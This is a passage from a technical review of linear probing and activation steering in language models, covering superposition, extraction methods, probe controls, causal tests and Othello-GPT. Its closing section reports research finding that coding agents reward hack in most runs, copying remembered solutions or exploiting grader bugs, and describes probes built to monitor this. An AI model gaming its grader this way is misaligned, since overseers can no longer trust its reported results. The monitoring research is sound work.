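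This is harder to reconcile with superposition among neurons than the estimates of how many functions a neuron has. If two unrelated features shared a neuron, using it for one should regularly add part of the other, which other neurons would have to cancel. But a concept spread thinly over hundreds of neurons might not be noticeable in any one of them. Shone and Dunlap found that getting a model to state a fact wrongly usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers, so a weighted sum over many numbers still tends to be better than a well-chosen neuron for reading a concept.

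### How many neurons are active at once

A reply to Goodfire raises the question that the capacity bounds turn on. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of Tigges and colleagues on 23 open models, keeping the limit of 2.9% on the rise in loss. In larger models, a smaller share of the neurons was enough, but the number still grew:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
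|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs roughly 4,600 neurons per layer for each token. If each neuron stood for a separate feature, $k$ would be in the thousands, not 20, and worst-case linear readability would be impossible. More likely, many neurons contribute to the same feature. But a model in which most neurons have a clear function can evidently still use very many of them at once. The original figure of 92.2% also left out a block that processes every token. With that block included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 8%.

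The choice of text may also matter. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes running the same tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Such text is a good place to look for superposition, because the errors it causes should appear when features that rarely occur together are active at the same time.

### Clean neurons and a crowded stream

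The capacity bounds apply to any list of numbers in a model, including the residual stream, where most probing and steering takes place. The findings about neurons concern the feedforward blocks, which are much wider than the stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, and all of them write into a stream of 4,096 numbers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not among the neurons, partly because compression is more necessary in the stream and partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise.

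If the neurons really are clean, the case for superposition in the stream is stronger. Llama's blocks contain about 459,000 neurons, or 112 for each of the stream's dimensions. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so the model can't simply reuse a direction for something else a few layers later. The stream must therefore hold more directions than it has dimensions, unless more than a hundred neurons, on average, write along each direction.

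Superposition in the stream also affects the connections between neurons. A later neuron that reads one feature also picks up a little of many others, because their vectors are not exactly perpendicular to its weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies such accidental connections in a one-layer transformer. These connections are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and Turner et al. expect them even when the features themselves are perfectly clean. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together, and overlap between such features does no harm.

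That would favour a layout in which features that often occur together have well-separated directions. The statistics of text have the opposite effect, at least in word vectors, where words that often appear together get similar vectors. The two tendencies can coexist, because a probe can respond weakly to a related feature even if the features' representation vectors overlap, as with "cat" and "happy". To find out how close language models come to the worst case, one could measure how strongly each probe responds to every other feature and compare that with how often the two features are active together.

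## How well concept directions can be recovered from large models

Researchers usually estimate a concept's direction from labelled examples, then test it by using it to detect the concept in new texts or to steer the model. Simple methods often detect concepts well, but how well steering works depends heavily on details such as which token's activations the researchers read.

### From labelled prompts to a vector

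In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) extract vectors for concepts such as a fear of marriage. They ask the model for its thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts begin with an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. The researchers label these prompts 1 and the rest 0. They record the activation at one token in every layer, which for Llama 3.1 8B gives 32 sets of 400 labelled vectors. An extraction method turns each set into one concept vector. To steer, they add a multiple of each layer's vector to the activations at every token.

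The labels can also come from existing text. Beaglehole and colleagues used sentences from two Wikipedia articles to find a direction that separates the physicist Isaac Newton from the American football player Cam Newton. They also fitted an RFM to the star ratings of product reviews. By changing how much of the resulting vector they added, they could gradually move the average rating in newly generated reviews between bad and good.

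A vector obtained this way reflects the chosen examples as well as the concept. *RepBench* (Li, Bai et al., 2026) used hidden states from some benchmarks to identify the same target among 16 in other benchmarks. Across 12 models, this worked 21% of the time with one benchmark on each side and 34% with three, compared with about 6% by guessing. Pooling several datasets evidently removes some dataset-specific effects, but many remain.

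### What five extraction methods find

A small example shows how the usual methods differ. Let $s$ be +1 if a concept is present and −1 if it is absent. Let $n$ be an unrelated property, such as the length of the text, with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Two neurons have the values $h_1=s+n$ and $h_2=n$. With plenty of data, and ignoring length, the methods give these vectors:

| Method | What it computes | Vector |
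|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | average activation with the concept minus the average without it | (1, 0) |
| Principal components | main direction of the differences between randomly paired examples | about (1, 0.9) |
| Linear regression | weights that predict the label with the smallest squared error | (1, −1) |
| Logistic regression | weights that best predict the label's log-odds | (1, −1) |
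| RFM | top eigenvector of the fitted predictor's AGOP | (1, −1) |

The last three methods find the weighted sum $h_1-h_2$, which equals $s$ exactly. The difference of means uses only $h_1$ and predicts the label correctly only 63% of the time, because $n$ varies far more than $s$. Principal components mostly follow $n$ for the same reason. Pairing each text with a version that differs only in the concept would cancel $n$ and give the direction (1, 0).

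For steering, the difference of means is the best choice in this example. Adding (1, 0) raises $s$ and leaves $n$ alone, while adding (1, −1) raises $s$ but also lowers $n$. A good read-out can therefore be a poor steering vector. Beaglehole and colleagues make the same point about languages. They found that vectors that distinguish English from Chinese also make a model translate. It is not obvious why they should, since the characters alone are enough to tell the two languages apart, and Beaglehole and colleagues regard the connection as an open question.

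In their tests, all five methods could steer a model into translating between human languages, with similar ratings. Translating Python programs into JavaScript was harder. The two regressions and the RFM did better than the difference of means, and principal components produced no valid translation. GPT-4o graded the programs, which is a weak check on code, so the researchers also ran 15 that had received the top grade. Fourteen passed at least five test cases, and the fifteenth did after they deleted an extra bracket.

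### Whether reading needs a nonlinear method

An RFM can use nonlinear patterns in the activations, so comparing it with a linear probe gives some idea of how much the probe misses. Beaglehole and colleagues made this comparison in the 2025 version of their study, for detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a language model). They fitted one predictor per layer, kept one or a few vectors from each, and trained a final predictor on the activations' components along these vectors. The table gives accuracies in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

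| Layer predictors / final predictor | HaluEval, questions | HaluEval, general | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM / RFM | 93.8 | 83.7 | 68.4 |
| RFM / linear | 93.7 | 84.6 | 68.4 |
| Linear / linear | 92.9 | 84.0 | 66.1 |
| Logistic / logistic | 93.5 | 81.8 | 61.4 |
| Best single layer, RFM | 91.6 | 82.0 | 63.9 |
| Best single layer, linear | 92.0 | 78.6 | 62.6 |
| Best single layer, logistic | 92.8 | 71.0 | 57.8 |

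On HaluEval's questions, combining RFMs across layers classifies 3 more answers in every 1,000 correctly than logistic regression does, and 9 more than linear regression does. In the best single layer, both linear methods beat the RFM. Nearly everything that the RFM can learn about these labels is therefore available to a weighted sum. (Llama itself got 60.0% when simply asked.)

The gaps are larger on the other two datasets. For HaluEval's general answers, the researchers reused vectors learned from the questions, and a logistic probe on a single layer fell 11 points behind the RFM. On FAVA, logistic regression combined across layers trailed the RFM by 7 points. Linear regression trailed by about 2, which is less than the typical variation of 4 points between test samples of 100 texts.

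Even these gaps are poor evidence for a nonlinear code. The "RFM / linear" method keeps a single vector per layer and combines the components by linear regression, so its final score is a weighted sum of activations, yet it does about as well as the version with RFMs at both stages. The RFM seems to help mainly by finding better weights for a linear read-out, perhaps because ordinary regression is poor at fitting thousands of weights from limited data.

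The results were similar on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests. In the best single layer of Llama 3.3 70B, the RFM had an F1 score of 0.850, compared with 0.731 for logistic regression and 0.669 for linear regression. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that are truly positive and the share of positive texts that are flagged.) The linear combination of one RFM vector per layer scored 0.847. On TruthGen, a benchmark of true and false statements, the three single-layer methods scored within 0.002 of one another.

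### Directions found without labels

Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a few vectors in a long list, don't need anyone to name a concept in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the training loss as

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_0,$$

where $x$ is the activation, $\hat x$ is the rebuilt version and $\lVert z\rVert_0$ counts the features in use. Each feature has one vector for detecting it and another for writing it back, so reading and steering directions can differ.

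When labels are available, supervised probes usually detect concepts better than sparse autoencoders do. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. When they chose the probe with the best validation score for each dataset, it was one built on autoencoder features 14 times, but average test performance was slightly lower than when those probes were excluded. Autoencoders also didn't help on average when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports a similar gap on artificial activations whose true features are known, with an F1 of 0.974 for logistic probes and about 0.88 for the best autoencoder.

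A single autoencoder feature that matches a concept is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders whose output vectors stayed random scored 0.70 on a test for such matches, the same as fully trained ones. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match by chance.

Autoencoders are more useful when there are no labels for what one wants to detect. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes detectors that learn only from safe texts and flag unusual ones. The probability that one such detector ranks an unsafe text above a safe one was 0.692 with raw activations and 0.806 with autoencoder features.

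*AxBench* (2025) found that autoencoders and other methods that edit activations steered models much less effectively than prompting and fine-tuning. Later work has narrowed the gap. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) did so by training on preferences between outputs. Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to choose autoencoder features and came close to the performance of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, though prompting still worked better. Choosing features this way gives up the main advantage of autoencoders, which is that they need no labels.

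### Steering towards 512 concepts

The largest test of supervised concept vectors is the final version of Beaglehole and colleagues' study, which appeared in *Science* in February 2026. It covers 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives examples of each:

- fears, such as marriage or buttons
- experts, such as a medievalist
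- moods, such as boastful or detachedly amused
- favourite places, such as Boston or Kuala Lumpur
- personas, such as Ada Lovelace.

In one example, the researchers fitted an RFM to 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 that weren't. After they added the resulting vectors, the model explained a famous photograph of the Earth as a conspiracy theorist would. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), finding a concept and steering towards it took under a minute on one graphics processor, with fewer than 500 examples.

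Steering also worked in languages such as Chinese and Hindi. This makes it less likely that the vectors merely promote certain English words, though a model could have separate directions for each language. A stricter test would extract a vector from prompts in one language and use it to steer responses in another.

The researchers also combined concepts. In the 2025 version, they added 1.2 times a vector for poetry to a vector for dishonesty in every layer, and the model produced dishonest answers in verse. Earlier researchers had reported that such sums failed. Beaglehole and colleagues show a handful of successful combinations but don't report how often a random pair of concepts would work. In Hewitt's steering experiments, the sum of two vectors produced an unrelated third behaviour.

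The *Science* paper also found that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". The researchers could test this only on models with public weights, because steering requires access to the activations. The finding is plausible, since larger models may represent more concepts distinctly, but later results suggest it depends partly on how the concept directions are extracted.

For each concept, the researchers asked a steered model five questions, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer fitted the concept. They tried several steering strengths and counted only the best answer to each question. If each of six strengths had an independent 20% chance of producing a lucky match, this rule would give a score of 74%. The scores therefore measure how well steering works when the best strength is picked afterwards for each question, rather than at one fixed strength.

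### Which token to read

Davarmanesh and colleagues used the same concepts and scoring to find out why steering failed for so many of them. Every prompt for Llama 3.1 8B ended with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the header of the model's turn, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The *Science* study had read the activation at the closing marker. Keeping the prompts and the RFM method fixed and changing only the token gave these scores, in per cent:

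| Token | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

The opening marker works seven times as well as the closing marker for fears, but much worse for moods. These tokens are identical in every prompt, so their activations can differ between prompts only because attention brings in information from earlier text. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore measure how much each token attends to the instruction that sets the concept. In each layer, they use the activation of the token with the highest total attention to that instruction, which raises the average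 from 49.3% to 78.2%.

Most of that gain comes from avoiding a bad token, since choosing the best single token for each class with hindsight would already give about 73.5%. The attention rule does not require steering the model first to find the best token, and it can choose a different token in each layer. But it is sensitive to its details. For example, averaging attention over the prompts instead of taking the maximum lowered the score for places from 77.9% to 52.7%.

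The choice of token generally mattered more than the choice of extraction method. With the difference of means, using the tokens chosen by attention instead of the closing marker raised the average score from 42.1% to 74.4%. Replacing the difference of means with an RFM then added only about 4 points. Linear regression was the exception, since it scored only 50.8% even with the tokens chosen by attention.

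### Labels and layers

Another problem was that prompts with the instruction were all labeled 1, as if the concept were equally active in each. An instruction to play someone who is afraid of snakes has a large effect on the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" but perhaps none on the answer to "What color is the sky?". Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced the 1 with the chosen token's attention to the instruction, and kept 0 for prompts without the instruction.

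These graded labels raised the RFM's average from 78.2% to 94.8%, and linear regression's from 50.8% to 83.5%. The main comparison tried more steering strengths with graded labels than with 0-or-1 labels, which could have inflated the graded labels' score. But giving the 0-or-1 labels a wider range of strengths left their average at about 78%, so the extra strengths don't seem to explain the improvement.

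The results were weaker for larger models. For Llama 3.1 70B, switching from 0-or-1 labels to graded labels lowered the average from 83.0% to 72.5%. With three times as many prompts and some rescaling of the data, graded labels reached 84.3% for that model and 85.9% for the newer Llama 3.3 70B, both still below the 8-billion-parameter model. With 0-or-1 labels and the original data, the newer 70-billion-parameter model averaged 74.7%, compared with 83.0% for the older one. So the *Science* finding about newer and larger models may not hold for every way of extracting a vector.

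Attention can also help identify which layers to steer. Davarmanesh and colleagues tested whether each layer's chosen token attended significantly more to the instruction than to randomly selected earlier tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this happened mostly in layers 5 to 20, which fits the usual finding that middle layers are best for steering. In the larger models, these layers were often near the start for Llama and near the end for Qwen. Steering the highest-scoring layers worked better than steering the lowest-scoring ones, although steering all layers worked best for the 8-billion-parameter model.

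### Letting the strength vary

Adding the same multiple of a vector everywhere can be too much for one prompt and too little for another. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep a fixed direction $d$ in each layer but calculate the strength from the current activation $h$:

$$\tilde h=h+(c\cdot h+b)\,d.$$

They learn $c$ and $b$ from ten prompts paired with examples of the desired output, using ordinary next-token training with the rest of the model frozen. If $c$ is zero, the method adds a constant vector. Otherwise the model can, for example, write positive text in one field of a form and negative text in another using the same sentiment vector.

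Hsu and colleagues tested several kinds of task in four models, without telling the models in the prompt what to do. These are some of the average scores, in per cent, with RFM directions:

| Task | Fixed strength | Variable strength |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5 | 93.8 |
| Step-by-step mathematics | 42.0 | 76.0 |
| Translation into Chinese or French | 43.3 | 65.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 86.0 | 87.5 |
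| Ornate vocabulary | 81.8 | 77.0 |

Steering with a fixed strength was enough for style and sentiment, but a variable strength helped on tasks where the right next step changes from word to word. With a fixed strength, the RFM averaged about 66% across the models, as did the difference of means, while logistic regression averaged 68%. With a variable strength, the RFM was about 3 points ahead of both.

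Only part of the improvement is evidence for better use of concept directions, because $c$ can learn part of the task itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, $c$ adds about 131,000 trainable parameters across the layers. Hsu and colleagues tested this by replacing the concept directions with random ones. With a fixed strength, the model's average score fell from 73.8% to 24.7%, so the direction clearly mattered. With a variable strength, it fell only from 83.6% to 63.1%.

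### Why a failed search is weak evidence

Llama 3.1 8B has directions for fears, but a poor search method can miss them and reasonably lead someone to conclude that they don't exist. Reading only the closing marker produced suitable answers to about one in ten questions about fears. The score rose to 74.5% when the researchers read a different token, and to 91.5% when they also chose tokens by attention and used graded labels.

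Ruling out a direction by steering would require trying every reasonable choice of token, layer, label and strength. Choosing one of four tokens in each of 32 layers already gives $4^{32}$ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. Even a perfect search for steering vectors would miss a concept that can be read from the model but not steered.

A failed linear probe is better evidence. Computers can reliably fit a regression for a given token, layer and set of labels. If a probe trained on plenty of examples still does badly on new ones, then probably no direction at that place predicts those labels well. A direction could still exist at another token or layer, or for another definition of the concept. In Othello-GPT, linear probes worked once the concept was redefined.

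If every failure is a reason to search again, no result can count against the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues make this complaint about its weak form. A longer search is also more likely to find a vector that works for the wrong reasons or only on the benchmark used. Davarmanesh and colleagues compared several versions of their method on the same 512 concepts, so the best version's 95% may be somewhat too high. It would be more convincing to settle the rules for choosing tokens, labels and strengths on some of the concepts and then apply them unchanged to the others, with random vectors as a control.

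## What a successful linear read-out proves

A search that finds a direction can mislead too. Davarmanesh and colleagues used 400 labelled prompts per concept, and each activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries. With so few prompts in so many dimensions, a linear read-out can fit even random labels perfectly.

### Why a perfect fit means little

A read-out of 4,096 entries has 4,097 adjustable numbers, one weight per entry and a constant. Requiring it to give exactly +1 or −1 on each of 400 prompts produces 400 linear equations. These have a solution for every choice of labels if the activations are in general position, meaning no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. Activations from different prompts usually meet this condition.

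In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings a read-out can fit when there are more points. Let $C(n,D)$ be the number for $n$ points and a read-out with $D$ adjustable numbers. When a new point arrives, every labelling that fitted the old points extends to at least one label for the new point. It extends to both labels if some boundary that separates the old points can pass exactly through the new one, and fixing the boundary there uses up one adjustable number. Therefore

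$$C(n+1,D)=C(n,D)+C(n,D-1),\qquad C(n,D)=2\sum_{k=0}^{D-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

A linear read-out of the two-neuron layer in the opening section has three adjustable numbers and four points to label, so read-outs can fit 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two exceptions are the XOR of "square" and "red" and its opposite. With the third coordinate, read-outs can fit all 16.

Linear read-outs from vectors with 4,096 entries can fit every labelling of up to 4,097 points, about 98% of the labellings of 8,000 points, exactly half for 8,194 and about 1% for 8,400. A perfect fit to 400 prompts is therefore no evidence about the concept.

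Accuracy on new prompts is a real test, because a probe trained on coin flips will get only about half of them right. But small test sets leave room for luck. On 100 new prompts, a useless probe scores 60% or more about 3% of the time. If a researcher tries 32 layers and reports the best one, the chance of such a score rises to as much as 60%. (It is lower in practice, since neighbouring layers have similar activations.)

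*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous case of this problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, and it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

### What the usual controls rule out

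Good accuracy on enough new prompts rules out luck, but several other explanations remain. Researchers test them with different comparisons:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random labels, one for each word | The probe has memorized words |
| The same network with random weights | Training wasn't needed to make the property readable |
| A probe on the raw input | The property was already linear in the input |
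| Examples from a new context | The probe relies on something peculiar to the first dataset |

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the first comparison in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such tags only by recognizing individual words. They call the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control "selectivity".

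| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe is much better than the linear probe at memorizing but hardly better at the real task. Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags, probably because a small number of common words make up much of any text. The choice of measure can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

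Low selectivity is hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although other tests suggested it was the most selective probe in the comparison. The control assumes that the activations contain nothing that helps with random tags, but they contain the identity of the word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That seems fair, but the property might have been just as readable before training.

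Some random-label controls test very little. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe that learns which tokens to read predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with 87.98% accuracy, while a linear probe on a single token reached 31.85%. The first probe did no better than chance when trained on random labels, which the paper presents as evidence that it reads out the answer rather than computing it. But a probe trained on random labels cannot learn the real answers, so it would score at chance even if the same probe, trained on real labels, could solve the questions on its own.

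A better control leaves the suspected shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, which leaves position as useful as before. All 50 main probes beat this control, with average gains in AUROC (the probability of ranking a successful activation above an unsuccessful one) of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

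Testing a probe in new contexts can reveal another kind of shortcut. If the true statements in a dataset happen to be longer than the false ones, a probe for truth may measure length instead. New statements from the same dataset will share this pattern, so exposing the mistake requires statements from a dataset without it. How well a direction transfers depends largely on its abstraction score, so a failure to transfer can mean either that the probe relied on a shortcut or that the concept's direction changes with context.

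### How much an untrained network provides

If feature learning explains why concepts are readable, they should be much easier to read after training than before. Alain and Bengio's random network was early evidence that the difference can be small. *The Dead Salmons* repeats the comparison for language models, using 100 random versions of each network. The fraction of random networks that match or beat the trained one is, apart from a small correction, the probability of doing at least as well without training.

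The first experiment probed BERT, an early language model, for whether film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. A probe can succeed on a random network because the network still gives different words different vectors. The experiment averaged the activations over all the words in a sentence, and a probe can learn from such averages that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. The experiment may also have missed a real benefit of training BERT, because each probe had 900 training sentences for 768 activation entries, few enough that it could have fitted almost any labels.

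For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. *The Dead Salmons* points out that the other layers also contain this information. They don't beat the random networks because much of it is already linear in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

The third experiment used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random networks kept the trained word vectors, and only the later layers had random weights. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. So training did make geography readable, but mostly in the word vectors, as the view based on text statistics would predict.

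More recent models show a larger difference. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw activation dimensions without training a probe and repeats the search on an untrained copy. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

| Model | Random weights | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 |

The untrained models scored between a third and a half of the way from chance to the trained score. But none of the 175 features reached 0.75 in untrained Qwen or Gemma, and only 11 did in untrained Mistral. The paper attributes the untrained scores to similarities between input vectors that survive random layers. It used one set of random weights per architecture, so the exact figures could differ with another set.

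The conclusion we can draw from comparing a pretrained network with a randomized one depends on which weights are randomized. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) studies semantic roles, or who did what to whom in a sentence. It trains the word vectors and the output layer in both networks, but the layers in between are pretrained in one and random in the other. If the pretrained network does better, the advantage must come from what its middle layers learned in pretraining. Semantic roles suit this test because the words alone don't determine them. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, but the roles are reversed.

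Feature learning therefore seems to explain only part of a linear read-out's success on properties that are largely evident from individual words. It should matter most for properties that depend on how words or other inputs combine.

### Reading XORs of unrelated concepts

Combinations of properties can also become linearly readable without serving any purpose. In January 2024, Samuel Marks reported on the forum LessWrong that linear probes on LLaMA-2 could decode XORs of unrelated properties, such as whether a statement is true and whether some irrelevant word appears in the prompt. These XORs have no obvious use in the model.

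Neurons that mix concepts can produce XORs by accident. In Yang and colleagues' theory, a very wide, untrained ReLU layer with random weights lowers the abstraction score of two equally strong concepts from 1 to $1/(\pi-1)$. The noise ratio is then $(\pi-2)/\pi$, so the XOR component has about 36% of the squared length of each concept's own component.

In a language model, two given concepts have only a small effect on most neurons. If each accounts for 1% of the variance in the neurons' weighted sums, and the rest varies independently, the noise ratio is roughly 0.006 and the abstraction score roughly 0.99. With thousands of neurons and enough examples, a probe might still find the XOR. This could explain why XORs can be readable even though ordinary concept probes transfer well between contexts, which they couldn't do if the XOR components were strong.

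Linear read-outs also cannot recover every XOR at once. Suppose 1,000 concepts vary independently and each is present half the time. They form 499,500 pairs, and the XORs of these pairs are uncorrelated. Linear read-outs of 4,096 neurons span at most 4,096 dimensions, apart from a constant. They can therefore explain at most 4,096/499,500, or 0.8%, of each XOR's variance on average, by the same argument that limits fixed kernels on parities. An XOR is much easier to decode in a dataset of short, similar sentences where little else varies.

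The XOR results weaken the inference that if a probe can read a feature, the network represents it for a reason. To find out whether later layers use the feature, researchers have to change it and see how the network's output changes.

### Changing an activation to test its role

A causal test changes the activation while the model runs. Researchers can erase the component along a direction, add more of it, or replace it with its value from another input. Replacement is usually the most informative because it tests a specific prediction. If the model uses a layer's shape direction, replacing a red square's component along that direction with a circle's should make the model answer as it would for a red circle. The same change along a random direction should have no such effect.

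An erasure test can miss a feature that the model uses. *The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example in which two neurons, $A$ and $B$, both copy the input $X$, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Erasing either neuron alone doesn't change the output, because the other is enough. But setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, so the output does depend on $A$. Large networks contain many such backups, so an erasure that has no effect is weak evidence that a feature is unused.

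### Othello-GPT's board

The best-known case of a read-out that passed causal tests is Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained the model to predict legal Othello moves from the list of earlier moves. The model never saw a board, but knowing which stones are where helps in choosing legal moves reliably, and each move can flip many stones at once.

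Linear probes did poorly at classifying squares as black, white or empty. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified fewer than 2% of squares in the trained network's best layer but about a quarter in an untrained network, so the power of the probe alone couldn't explain the result. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the non-linear probe classified one stone as the opposite colour. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

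Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) got the 99% accuracy mentioned in the opening section with linear probes for "mine" and "yours". The choice of labels matters a great deal. Let $m$ be +1 for a stone that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's stone, and let $p$ be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. A stone is black when $mp=1$. If the layer stores $m$ along a vector $u$, the direction for "mine" is the same on every turn, but the step from a white stone to a black one is $2u$ when Black is to move and $-2u$ when White is. The direction for "black" therefore reverses on every turn, which gives an abstraction score of −1, and a probe fitted to all turns together can barely separate black stones from white ones.

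Adding and subtracting the directions for the new labels also changed the model's moves to fit the edited board, about as reliably as the non-linear method had. The new labels suit the game better because the rules are the same for both players. A model that represents "mine" and "yours" can use one procedure for both players without representing which colour it is playing.

So a linear probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong concept. Redefining the concept so that a probe can read it is not convincing by itself, but this redefinition is also simple, follows from the rules and predicted the results of new interventions.

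### The limits of causal matching

Li and colleagues used a non-linear probe to make their edits, which raises the question of how complicated a probe can be before causal tests lose their value. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) studies tests that map a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm, exchange a variable between two inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. It proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network passes such a test for any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

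Suppose a layer has one neuron, with the values 1 for a red square, 2 for a blue circle, 3 for a red circle and 4 for a blue square, and that the network classifies all four correctly. A non-linear map, such as a lookup table, can translate each value into a shape and a colour. To test whether the network uses these variables, we can turn the red square into a circle by changing "square" to "circle", looking up "red circle" and setting the neuron to 3. The network will then give the correct answer for a red circle, because 3 is the neuron's value for that input. The test succeeds for any variables that tell the four inputs apart, so it can't show that the network uses shape and colour.

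Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in networks that can't do the task at all. Their maps matched randomly initialized language models to an algorithm with 100% accuracy on a task that requires working out which of two people receives something. With a flexible enough map, it is possible to find activations that happen to produce the required output.

Restricting the map to linear functions makes success much harder and therefore more informative. But the restriction assumes that the network represents its variables linearly, so if the test fails, either the algorithm or that assumption could be wrong. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade the map's complexity against its accuracy. Small non-linear probes can still provide good evidence, as in Othello, where the researchers trained the probe to read the board rather than to make the edits succeed. Such a test should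 always include an untrained network.

### Probes for reward hacking

Researchers now use read-outs outside the controlled datasets used to fit them. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) looks for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. A coding agent might copy a remembered solution or exploit a bug in the grading program. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, for three of the most capable open models: Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max.

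The probe's direction is the difference between average activations on simple synthetic examples of code. To check its meaning, the researchers searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One describes computer makers who design machines to be fast only during speed tests. Another describes an image-processing network that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither passage is about coding agents, which suggests that the direction represents something like gaming a measure rather than just unusual code.

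Goodfire reports that the probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch hacks that language models miss when reading an agent's written reasoning. Moving from toy code to real agents is a demanding test of transfer. If 96% of runs contain hacking, a monitor that flags every run is 96% accurate, so the rate of false alarms on honest runs matters more than accuracy.

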